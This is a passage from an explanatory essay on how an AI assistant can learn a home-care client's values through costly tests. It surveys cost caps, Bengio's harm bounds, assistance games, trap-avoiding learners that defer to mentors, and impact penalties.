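The expected cost is the average of the three costs, weighted by the priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For the day without help, this is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.7. The net value is the value of information minus the expected cost.

The same event often produces both a test's harm and its evidence. Clients who fit Comfort complain during the day without help because the day goes badly for them. The assistant could do less harm by withholding help for only an hour, but a client who fits Comfort might get through that hour without complaining.

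### Four ways to set a limit

The simplest limit is a cap on expected cost. With a cap of 3, the assistant may ask its question or try the day without help, but it may not share the data. Research on safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents to earn reward without doing too much damage, usually works with a cap of this kind. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, give the standard form:

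maximise the expected total reward, subject to: expected total cost ≤ d

The totals cover everything the agent does, and later costs usually count for less. A separate cap on each test would be much looser, because the assistant could ask a question every ten minutes without exceeding it.

A test can have a low expected cost and still risk severe harm if that harm is improbable. Suppose the assistant had reason to lower the probability of Privacy to 0.02 and kept the ratio between the other two models the same. The expected cost of sharing the data would fall to about 2.5, which is within the cap, but a client who fits Privacy would still lose 50.

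A cap on worst-case cost avoids this because it ignores the probabilities. The worst-case costs are 1, 5 and 50, so a cap of 3 allows only the question. The drawback is that a single far-fetched model on the list can rule out a test.

An option between these two is to cap the expected cost under the least favourable prior in some range. Suppose the assistant suspects that up to 0.2 of its prior probability is on the wrong model. For the day without help, the least favourable change moves 0.2 from Independence, where the cost is 0, to Comfort, where it is 5, which raises the expected cost by 1, to 3.7. For sharing the data, the least favourable change moves 0.2 from Comfort to Privacy and raises the expected cost from 11.2 to 21.2. The expected cost of the question stays at 1.

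The last rule sets no cap. The assistant runs a test only if its value of information exceeds its expected cost, which means only if its net value is positive. With a cap of 3 for the other rules, the results are:

| Rule | Question | Day without help | Sharing the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on expected cost | yes (1) | yes (2.7) | no (11.2) |
| Cap on worst-case cost | yes (1) | no (5) | no (50) |
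| Cap under the least favourable prior | yes (1) | no (3.7) | no (21.2) |
| Positive net value | yes (1.8) | yes (2.5) | no (−5.7) |

The assistant still has to choose among the tests that pass, and plausible criteria lead to different choices. The question gives the most information per unit of expected cost, but only slightly more than the day without help (0.21 bits versus 0.20). The day without help has the highest net value, and sharing the data gives the most information in total.

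Net value is the best of these criteria for choosing a test because it counts what the client gains and loses, but it is a poor safeguard by itself. If the later decision mattered five times as much, sharing the data would have a value of information of 27.5 and a net value of 16.3. The day without help would still be better, but if it were unavailable, an agent using net value alone would share the data, despite a one-in-five chance that the client would lose 50. The agent can avoid this by choosing the test with the highest net value among those that satisfy a cap.

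### Priors that are only guesses

The range of 0.2 represents Dearnaley's concern about guessed priors. He proposed that an agent start with a range of priors, update all of them as evidence comes in, and judge each plan by the updated probabilities that make it look worst. Enough good evidence makes the updated probabilities converge, so the agent becomes less pessimistic as it learns.

The assistant can use this to make a dangerous test safer. Suppose it asks two different versions of the earlier question about days with the sensors on or off, each with the same response probabilities as before, and the client chooses to be observed both times:

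| | Expected cost of sharing the data | Under the least favourable prior |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 11.2 | 21.2 |
| After one answer | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| After two answers | 1.4 | 2.4 |

After two answers, sharing the data stays within a cap of 3 even under the least favourable prior, and its net value of 4.4 is the highest of the three tests. Two low-cost questions about privacy have therefore made an informative test acceptable. However, one in a hundred clients who fit Privacy would give both answers by mistake and then lose 50, so a cap on worst-case cost would still rule out the test.

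Pessimism also corrects for a bias that Dearnaley mentions, the optimizer's curse. Suppose twenty tests each cost 3, and each of the assistant's estimates is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one test will almost certainly seem to cost 2, and the assistant will choose it because of that error. The more tests the assistant compares, the more it should distrust the lowest estimate.

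Dearnaley compares his proposal to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making in which a hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified and the agent assumes those parts will turn out as badly as possible. Dearnaley thinks this is too pessimistic, because an agent with mistaken beliefs behaves somewhat like one that acts at random, so its mistakes move outcomes towards what random action would produce. His example is a multiple-choice test with five options per question. Someone who knows nothing should expect to score about 20%, but a strict worst-case assumption gives 0%, a score that takes knowledge to achieve reliably.

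The difference affects what the assistant may try. If it considers rearranging the client's kitchen, under worst-case reasoning it must assume the arrangement the client would hate most. On Dearnaley's view, it should expect something like a random arrangement. That would be bad enough to deter the assistant if the client has arranged the kitchen carefully, but it might be an improvement if the kitchen is in chaos. His version requires an estimate of how a random change would turn out, which he admits the agent may not have. It is also less suited to tests such as sharing the data, which isn't a random change for a client who fits Privacy because it damages what that client cares about most.

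### Proving a limit on harm

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has proposed a limit for cases in which the harm would be catastrophic. It requires a system that keeps track of many theories about the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the reason for keeping so many, which is that several explanations usually fit the same data and a system that settles on one of them can be confidently wrong. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, suggests rejecting an action if the system can find even one theory for which

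probability of the theory × probability of harm under the theory > threshold

If sharing the data is certain to do serious harm under Privacy and never does so under the other models, the product is 0.2, so a threshold of 0.01 rules the test out. After the two answers about sensors, the product falls to 0.003, so the test passes.

The result depends on how finely the list divides the possibilities. If the assistant replaced Privacy with fifty more specific models, such as one for a client who objects only to bathroom records and another for sleep records, each might have a probability of 0.004. Each would pass on its own, although together they still amount to a 20% risk.

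In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out when a related rule puts a provable limit on the true risk. They illustrate it with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. A majority vote could go wrong by overruling that member, but the highest probability of harm that any member gives is always at least as high as the correct member's. In practice, some members are more credible than others, so the agent needs a way to decide who stays on the committee.

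The main theorem limits the cost of a test in three steps. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.2 and the agent accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails.

1. The probability of the true theory is unlikely ever to fall very far. If that theory generates the data, then 1 divided by its probability doesn't rise on average as data arrive. Here it starts at 5. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value. The true theory's probability therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 0.01.
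2. The agent ranks the theories by probability. It keeps each theory that holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is just below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, the true theory stays on the committee for good with a probability of at least 95%.
3. As long as the true theory stays on the committee, the true probability of harm is never higher than the highest figure from any member. This holds for every action and at every point in time.

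The home-care assistant doesn't know which model is true, so it should calculate α from its smallest prior, which is 0.2. After one answer about the sensors, Privacy has a probability of 0.028 and is still on the committee, so the assistant can't share the data. After two answers, Privacy's probability is 0.003 and it is no longer on the committee.

The theorem allows for data that depend on the agent's earlier actions, which is essential for an agent that chooses its tests. But it requires a countable list of theories that includes the true one, a specification of harm (though its meaning may differ between theories) and correctly calculated probabilities. A long list of theories also weakens the theorem. If the true theory's prior is one in a million, α must be below one in twenty million, and the committee will include very many implausible theories.

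In an easier version, the data are independent samples from one fixed source and no two theories make the same predictions. Each theory's score is its own probability multiplied by the probability of harm it predicts. Once there are enough data, the highest-scoring theory's predicted probability of harm is a valid upper limit on the true probability. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

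Bengio and colleagues tried both versions on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The agent learned which levers paid well, but any payout above a certain level blew up the machine and ended the game. A guardrail blocked each lever whose estimated probability of an explosion was above a threshold. In 10,000 games of up to 25 moves, a committee with a very low α blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the committee blocked few levers and the agent often died. Intermediate values were more useful in practice, but the committee then performed only about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. In this game, getting the guarantee therefore meant giving up much of the reward.

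The game also shows why limiting the risk of each action isn't enough. An agent that takes a 10% chance of an explosion on every move has a 93% chance of dying within 25 moves.

A guarantee that holds only when the true theory is on the list does not help an assistant whose client wants company above all, if the list omits that theory. Bengio considers missing theories the most serious danger. He considers extra theories a minor problem, because they only make the system more cautious. He therefore wants the system to consider every theory that people have proposed and discard those that the data contradict. This would help with familiar values, but not with a value that nobody has described.

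In the latest version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the predicted harm of giving an answer with the predicted harm of withholding it. The system withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm) by more than a set amount. This comparison accounts for the fact that doing nothing can also be harmful. But raising the risk from 0.01% to 0.02% adds about as much to the log-odds as raising it from 1% to 2%, so the rule mostly limits how many times larger the risk can become. The researchers state that their argument covers harm that the system's data would lead it to expect, but not honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. If nothing in the home-care data suggests that a client minds being watched, such a guardrail could let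 the assistant share the records.

### Asking only when it pays

In an assistance game, the net-value rule follows from the agent's goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and others, 2016) defined these games. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff, but the robot doesn't know the reward function. Because they share the payoff, a question that wastes the person's time lowers the robot's payoff by the same amount. The robot gains from the answer only if it acts better afterwards, so the best plan includes a question only when the expected improvement is worth more than the time. Soares's imagined system, which spent a week asking about wind patterns, would score badly.

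Suppose the assistant has narrowed its list to Comfort and Independence, and acting on the right model is still worth 20. Its question about the two days costs 1 and gets the expected answer 80% of the time, so it is worth asking only while the probability of Comfort is between 0.25 and 0.75. Higher stakes widen this range, but never beyond 0.2 to 0.8. Below 0.2 or above 0.8, one answer can't change the decision, so only a series of questions could be worthwhile.

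Maximising the expected payoff sets no upper limit on harm. A robot that does this will run a test that devastates one client in a hundred if the gains to the others are large enough.

It is also difficult to calculate, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe about the person's goals. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), this is too slow to do while the robot is running, even with methods that are exponentially faster than the obvious one. The paper gives an exact solution for a class of problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version in which the person and the robot play repeatedly, and presents fast algorithms whose long-run reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best joint strategy would have earned. No fast algorithm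 can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

Approximate methods have made more progress in practice. Earlier experiments had about ten or fewer possible values for the reward, with goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a building environment, similar to the video game Minecraft, where the person may have any of about 10⁴⁰⁰ goals.

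### Can caution rule out every test?

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that collects its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case under those models. They accept that such an agent explores too little, so they let it hand decisions to a human mentor. They also cite Gaskett (2003), who found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

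Changing the percentage can change the worst-case cost abruptly. At 95%, the home-care assistant has to consider all three of its models, and the worst-case cost of sharing the data is 50. At 75%, it has to consider only Comfort and Independence. The worst-case cost falls to 4, but the assistant ignores a model with a one-in-five chance of being true.

Whether pessimism forbids testing also depends on what the agent compares. If the assistant runs a test only when its net value is positive under every prior in the range of 0.2, it can't run any of them. One prior in that range moves 0.2 of the probability from Independence to Comfort, which gives Comfort a probability of 0.7. Under that prior, the question can't change the decision, so it is worth nothing and costs 1. The day without help would be worth 1.3 and cost 3.7, and sharing the data would be worth 3.7 and cost 10.4.

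But this treats acting without a test as the safe option, which it isn't. If the assistant simply acts on Comfort, the least favourable prior gives Comfort a probability of only 0.3, and the decision is worth 6. The assistant can judge its other plans in the same way, each by the prior that is worst for that plan:

| Plan | Expected worth, after costs, under the least favourable prior |
|---|---|
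| Act on Comfort at once | 6.0 |
| Ask the question, then act | 8.6 |
| Try a day without help, then act | 8.5 |
| Share the data, then act | −9.6 |

If the assistant is equally pessimistic about every plan, it will favour the two milder tests, because their results protect it against a bad prior. This argument holds only when the assistant has to make some decision anyway. If it could leave the client's routine alone without losing anything, its pessimism might well lead it to do that.

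### Rankings and amounts

All these rules require knowing how large each cost is, but people can more readily say which of two experiences was worse than how bad each one was. Suppose the assistant learns how four clients ranked their days without help from best to worst. Their costs might be 0, 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 1.5, or 0, 1, 2 and 50, with an average of 13.25. Both sets give the same ranking, but only the first satisfies a cap of 3.

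Li and colleagues examine this problem in the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula applied to two options. When fitted to comparisons, the model tends to produce costs spread symmetrically around the middle. Real costs in safety problems often have a long tail, because one accident leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to be in danger a moment later. The fitted model therefore underestimates the average cost, so the agent's estimated cost is within its limit when its real cost isn't.

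Their remedy has people label each episode safe or unsafe, as well as compare pairs of episodes. Each label amounts to a comparison with an imagined episode exactly on the limit. The researchers also add a "dead zone", which pushes the estimated costs of unsafe episodes further above the limit. They prove that this makes the upper tail of the estimated costs heavier, and they report better safety and reward than rival methods on standard benchmarks. But the heavier tail isn't necessarily accurate, because the labels show that a day was unacceptable but not whether it cost the client 4 or 50, and the width of the dead zone is partly a guess about that.

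Asking clients whether a day was acceptable, as well as which of two days was worse, would help the home-care assistant. It would still have to learn from someone how bad the unacceptable days were.

### A common scale for rival models

The expected cost of sharing the data includes a cost of 4 under Independence and 50 under Privacy. Adding these makes sense only if a unit means the same under both models. A person's choices can't guarantee this, because the Boltzmann formula predicts the same behaviour when every reward is doubled and β is halved.

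Suppose the assistant instead divides each model's costs by that model's largest cost, so that the worst test costs 1 under every model. The expected costs become 0.18 for the question, 0.504 for the day without help and 0.500 for sharing the data. Sharing the data, the most dangerous test, now has a slightly lower expected cost than the day without help. Each model still ranks the tests in the same order, and only the scale of the models' costs relative to each other has changed.

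The same difficulty arises when a robot serves several people. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that tries to maximise the sum of people's payoffs, which assumes that the payoffs are comparable. They warn that impossibility theorems about voting apply to such games and that people may misrepresent their preferences to influence the robot. Rival models of one client can't lie to the assistant, so misrepresentation isn't a problem for them, but their payoffs still need a common unit.

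One solution is to choose something that is about equally bad under every model and measure other costs against it. In the home-care figures, this unit is a question, which always has a cost of 1. A cost of 50 under Privacy then means that having the family see the records is as bad for the client as answering fifty questions. This assumes that a question bothers all clients about equally. If clients who fit Privacy find a question twice as annoying as other clients do, all their other costs should double too.

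An agent does not need a common scale for comparing harms across models if it asks only whether each model counts an outcome as serious harm. Bengio's rule works this way, since it uses each theory's probability of harm but not the amount. Somebody still has to decide where serious harm begins under each model, and the agent can no longer weigh a small harm under a probable model against a larger one under an improbable model.

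### When one person's test helps another

The assistant's priors and its probabilities for each response come from earlier clients. Some of them may have spent a miserable day without help so that later clients wouldn't have to. Adding up the expected cost over all clients doesn't show how it is divided among them.

Adaptive experiments distribute burdens and benefits in the same uneven way. Gautheron and colleagues tested 200 people on up to fifteen trivia questions, choosing each question by its information gain and stopping when no remaining question would be informative enough. People answered about ten questions on average, and a simulation with data from an earlier study retained 96% of the information with 37% fewer questions. The first participants answered almost all fifteen, however, because the software didn't yet have estimates of how hard the questions were. The researchers point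 out that later participants probably receive more accurate results. This hardly matters in a trivia quiz, but the researchers suggest that it may be better to calibrate the questions first if the results have consequences for participants.

In a clinical trial, participants also bear the consequences of the treatment. The treatment that currently looks best is good for the next patient, while a less familiar one may teach the doctors more and so help later patients. The scoring rule of Gautheron and colleagues handles this tradeoff with a weight on desirable outcomes. At a weight of zero, the software chooses tests only for the information they provide. At a very high weight, it always repeats whatever looks best and may never find something better. In their second experiment, they looked for the trivia question that best distinguished people with a college education from those without.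 The method found it up to about three times as often as a design that divided the questions evenly.

No participant in that experiment lost anything by getting an uninformative question, so it doesn't show what the weight should be when people can get hurt. A provider of home-care assistants would have to decide how much discomfort its first clients may bear to benefit later ones. If it caps the expected harm for each client separately, gains to later clients can't offset harm to an earlier one.

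## What if a test could do lasting harm?

The figure of 50 for sharing the sensor data represents the harm as a one-time loss that the assistant could make up for elsewhere. That may be wrong for a client who fits Privacy. If sharing the records ends the client's trust, the client may refuse help and answer questions curtly for years, which would reduce the value of everything the assistant could do well later. Researchers who study learning agents use the word "trap" for a state like this, in which an agent can never make up for what it has lost.

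### Why the usual guarantees miss traps

Most theory about learning by trial and error judges a learner by its regret, which is the total reward a fully informed agent would have earned minus the total the learner earned. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Suppose an assistant makes tea in each of five ways ten times and then sticks to the client's favourite. It makes 40 cups that the client likes less, which is 40% of the first 100 cups but 0.4% of the first 10,000.

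This works because a bad cup of tea doesn't affect the next one. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, shows how the reasoning fails with two states and two actions. In the first state, action A earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is. Action B moves it to the second state, where it earns 0 forever. Another environment is the same except that A and B swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can learn only by acting, and in one of the two, its first action traps it in the second state. Its loss there is about 1,000 over 1,000 steps and about 10,000 over 10,000, so the average loss per step never shrinks.

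An agent that can predict events perfectly can still fall into the same kind of trap if it doesn't know which value model is right. Suppose the assistant knows that relatives who have the records will visit more often and ask how the client slept. The client would welcome this help for years if Comfort is right, but resent it for years if Privacy is right. Withholding the records is less drastic, because the assistant can still share them later.

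The standard guarantees avoid the problem of traps by assumption. Some apply only to environments where every mistake is recoverable, and others assume the agent can start afresh at regular intervals. A third kind compares the agent's performance with the best possible from its current position. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that an agent in a trap then counts as a success, because it could do no better from there.

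### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this forgiving standard, called strong asymptotic optimality, is dangerous to pursue. An agent meets it if, in every environment with computable probabilities, the expected future reward of its policy approaches the best available from wherever it has ended up.

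The theorem is that for such an agent, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps meeting a recognisable kind of situation in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some minimum probability. So the agent either destroys itself or ends up with no recognisable opportunity to do so. The researchers call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it was unable to harm itself.

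The theorem requires one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever.

1. Suppose the agent has carried out some plan, such as sending records to relatives, only a finite number of times, although suitable occasions keep arising.
2. Imagine a second environment that has matched the real one so far, but in which carrying out the plan once more brings maximal reward forever. This environment is computable too, so the agent must also approach optimal behaviour there.
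3. While the agent avoids the plan, its experience is the same in both environments. If it never tries the plan again, it falls short in the second environment forever, which contradicts its optimality. It must therefore try again, and the same reasoning applies after every further attempt.
4. Each attempt has at least some fixed probability of causing the event. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through 5,000 attempts is about 0.7%, and the chance of getting through infinitely many is zero.

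Without the No Heaven assumption, an agent might already be earning so much that no imagined reward could tempt it. But Cohen and colleagues note that even without this assumption, the result holds for all asymptotically optimal agents then designed. They also prove a slightly weaker version for agents that need only approach optimal behaviour on average over time.

The theorem is about an immortal agent that can't rule out any computable environment. A home-care assistant has only three value models and a few years of service, so for it the theorem is mainly an argument against trying to settle every doubt by experiment. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he might be missing out all the time and would never know. He sensibly stayed on the ground, which meant giving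 up asymptotic optimality.

An agent that maximises expected value can also stop testing. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, a familiar action always earns 0.5. Another earns 0 until some unknown moment and 1 afterwards, and the agent thinks there is a one-half probability that this moment never comes. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But after a failure at step 100, the probability that the action will ever earn 1 is below 1%. Another try would be worth at most about 0.46, less than the familiar action's 0.5, so the agent stops trying. The agent is following the net-value rule, which protects it only as far as its priors are sound, because it will walk into any trap it wrongly thinks improbable.

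### Handing the decision to a mentor

A mentor who already knows which actions are safe can supply the information that the agent can't safely collect. In Kosoy's method, the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world responds and how the mentor behaves. At the start of each interval, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and plans as if it were true. Before each action, the agent checks every remaining hypothesis. If the mentor would never take that action in that state under even one of them, the agent hands the decision to the mentor and watches. The method treats anything the mentor would sometimes do as safe because the mentor never enters traps.

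Suppose the mentor is a carer who has known the client for years. If the client fits the Privacy hypothesis, this carer would never send the records to the family. The assistant therefore leaves the decision to the carer as long as Privacy is on its list. As in Bengio's committee of theories, the assistant removes a hypothesis from the list when its probability falls below a threshold.

Kosoy proves limits on the regret and the number of handovers. The limit on regret grows with the agent's planning horizon to the power of 3/4, and the number of handovers, except with a small probability, grows with the horizon to the power of 1/4. A horizon 16 times as long allows eight times the regret and twice the handovers, so the allowed regret per step halves. The mentor may be mediocre most of the time, as long as it never enters a trap and has at least a small probability of taking the best action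 in each state. The proof also requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designer has to set the agent's parameters in advance for a particular horizon.

Cohen and Hutter allow an infinite list of world models and a world that never returns to the same state. At each step, their pessimistic agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs. The agent defers to the mentor if the modeled mentor would beat the agent's worst-case estimate in that world by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever its worst-case estimate is zero. The more the mentor might gain, the more often the agent defers. In the long run, the probability of deferring falls to zero and the agent does at least as well as the mentor.

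Their other main result concerns events that have never happened. By making the agent pessimistic enough, designers can ensure, with any probability short of certainty, that it will never cause such an event unless the mentor has done so first. The designers don't need to be able to define the event, as long as it belongs to a class of limited complexity that they fixed beforehand.

This offers some protection for values that nobody thought to list. If no carer has ever left the client alone for a week, a sufficiently pessimistic assistant probably won't either, even if loneliness is missing from all its value models. The same caution could keep it from suggesting harmless things that no carer has tried, such as a picnic. The protection against an event ends once the mentor has caused it. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculations are intractable in general, and their proof assumes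 that the agent's models include a true model of the world.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter also built an agent, Mentee, that asks for help more often when it expects to learn more from watching its mentor. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it eventually has little left to learn and its requests die away. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. On average, it earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

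Mentee explores safely if its mentor is safe, but its other actions have no such guarantee. It could still enter a trap while doing what it mistakenly believes is best.

### When no situation repeats exactly

Kosoy's agent may meet the same state many times, but no two mornings in a client's home are identical. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, rely on similarity instead. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities over all steps is the probability of avoiding it altogether. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. To carry advice from one situation to another, it needs an assumption called local generalization:

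difference in safety between the mentor's action for this situation and the mentor's action for another one ≤ L × distance between the two situations

For example, a spot of 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably calls for much the same response as a spot of 3 mm.

Similarity alone does not make an agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's questions become rare, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. In their example, each situation is a point on a line. Suppose the line has 10,000 sections, a separate coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section, and L is 1. The wrong action then adds a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that has asked about only a few sections guesses wrong about half the time in the rest. Each mistake adds little risk, but over a million steps the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe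 is about four in a million.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn from examples. It then uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do, and asks occasional random questions to train it. The agent also keeps a record of the situations in which it asked because they looked unfamiliar, along with the mentor's choice in each. If the record contains no similar situation in which the mentor chose the action now predicted, the agent asks again. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the check for unfamiliar situations limits how bad each one can be. With this method, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero as the time horizon grows, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

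With the 2025 paper's settings, the agent makes about 30 mistakes in a million steps, if one number describes each situation, L is 1 and constants are left out. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so together they add at most about 0.03, or 3%.

That paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but follows a separate path, so an agent in a trap gets no credit for acting as well as it can there. They split the agent's shortfall into the part that comes from reaching worse states than the mentor and the part that comes from choosing worse actions in those states. An algorithm that is guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every environment the assumptions allow also keeps both parts small.

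Over T steps, the limits on regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as T to the power of (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Without constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Dimensions | Share of the first million steps with a question | How many times longer to halve the share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 |
| 2 | 10% | 64 |
| 5 | 32% | 4,096 |
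| 10 | 53% | about 4.2 million |

A morning in someone's home surely takes more than ten numbers to describe. The theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient in a dangerous world, but it doesn't guarantee that a home-care assistant would do so during its client's lifetime. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but they suggest that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks.

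The agent also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly. This is especially hard when it is learning values, because it already needs to know some of what it is trying to learn to judge which situations are similar. For example, an assistant that files heating records and bathroom records together as sensor data would treat sharing one as much like sharing the other, but a client who fits Privacy would not.

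### What the mentor has to know

Most of these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor is slightly careless, an agent that does nearly as well is still dangerous, because risks add up over many decisions, as in the slot-machine game. Plaut and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a mentor who is almost always safe.

A mentor can act safely without being able to recognise danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter observe that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions merely because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. Such people are safe when they choose the action themselves, but they may approve a harmful plan that someone else proposes. A carer who would never think of sending a month of bathroom records might still say yes to "May I send the family an update?" Handing the mentor a decision is therefore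 safer than asking permission, although it takes more of the mentor's time.

A carer can also be good at the job without knowing this client's values. A carer whose earlier clients all fitted Comfort may routinely send records to families, and an assistant that follows this example will learn that sharing is safe. The client can judge this better, but may not foresee how it would feel to have relatives know so much. Kosoy's assumption that the mentor never enters a trap therefore requires a mentor who already knows part of what the assistant's test is meant to find out.

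In all these models, the mentor responds before anything else happens. If the client falls in the bathroom at night and nobody answers the assistant's call, waiting may itself do lasting harm. The assistant then needs an instruction the client agreed to beforehand, such as when to call an ambulance.

### Keeping options open

An assistant without a mentor can still put off a step it can't reverse. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an agent that is unsure of the reward function and has to balance earning reward now, learning more about what people want, and preserving its ability to act on what it learns. It can't finish learning before it acts, because a household robot should be able to bake a cake without first finding out how people want their walls painted.

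To protect its options, the agent estimates the impact of each action:

impact = average over the reward functions of max(value of doing nothing − value of the action, 0)

The values include all the reward the agent can still get afterwards. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected value minus λ times its impact, where λ sets how much weight the agent gives to keeping options open. The impact formula counts only losses, so a gain under one reward function can't cancel a loss under another.

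Suppose that sharing the sensor data is worth 30 under Comfort, because the family could then help more, but still −4 under Independence and −50 under Privacy. With the original priors, the expected value is 0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 50 = 3.8, so an assistant that considered only expected value would share. The impact is 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 50 = 11.2. With a λ of 1, sharing scores 3.8 − 11.2 = −7.4 and doing nothing scores 0, so the assistant waits.

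In this example, the impact is the option value that sharing now destroys. If the assistant could find out the true model before deciding, it would share only under Comfort. That policy is worth 15 on average, while sharing now is worth 3.8, so the impact is 11.2. The assistant would realise all of this option value only if it could find out the true model without losing any value and sharing later were just as good as sharing now.

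Earlier work subtracted an impact penalty from the reward, so a plan with one irreversible step looked bad from the beginning and the agent might never start it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply the penalty only when the agent chooses its next action. The agent can then begin an ambitious plan and pause just before the step that would close off an option.

In one experiment, an agent works in a simulated kitchen with a limited supply of flour. It can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast, and it can't undo any of these steps. One source of information strongly favours cake and the other strongly favours toast, while both mildly favour pasta. If one of the sources is right, the agent should make dough and then stop, because it will need dough either way. But both sources may be wrong about their favourites, in which case pasta might be best, so the agent should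 leave the flour alone.

In the experiments, agents using the researchers' main method for combining the sources made dough, while agents using methods that allowed for separate errors about each food kept the flour. How many options an agent keeps open therefore depends on which mistakes it considers possible, and an agent that allows for every mistake may never cook anything.

The kitchen experiments tested only how the agent preserves its options. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not have the agent ask a question after it paused, because existing methods for planning the pause and the question together were slow and worked only where the agent could not lose options. The formula also treats doing nothing as having no impact. That assumption works for flour in a jar, but a client's illness may get worse while the assistant waits.

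### Asking only about side effects that could matter

Once the assistant pauses, it should ask about the possible harms that keep it from using a better plan. In 2018, Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed choosing questions about side effects by minimax regret. Regret is how much worse the agent's plan is than the best plan the person would have allowed. The agent chooses the questions that minimize the largest possible regret.

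Suppose the assistant has to clean the study and doesn't know whether the client would mind if it moved the papers on the desk or rolled up the rug. It treats both as forbidden until the client allows them. Cleaning around everything is worth 4, rolling up only the rug is worth 7, moving only the papers is worth 10, and doing both is worth 12. Unplugging the lamp wouldn't improve any plan, so the assistant has no reason to ask about it.

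If the client has time for one question, the assistant compares the worst outcomes:

| Question | Largest regret if the client says yes | Largest regret if the client says no | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| May I move the papers? | 12 − 10 = 2 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 3 |
| May I roll up the rug? | 12 − 7 = 5 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 |

If the assistant doesn't ask a question, the largest regret is 8, so it asks about the papers. It can calculate this without priors, which is useful when the priors are guesses. The disadvantage is that it would ask even if the client were almost certain to refuse.

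In this example, the assistant never causes a side effect without permission, so uncertainty about the client's values only makes the cleaning less thorough. But this protects only against side effects the assistant can foresee and describe. If the papers are in an order that only the client understands, and the assistant has no concept of that order, it may get permission to move them and then lose the order by putting them back in a neat pile.

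## Can people judge imagined outcomes instead of real ones?

Asking people to judge imagined outcomes is attractive because even a disastrous outcome never has to occur. The home-care assistant, for example, could find out how its client feels about sharing the sensor data without sharing any. It could show the client a short simulated film in which a daughter rings to ask why the kitchen light was on at three in the morning. If the client hates the film, the assistant has good evidence for Privacy, and the family has received no data.

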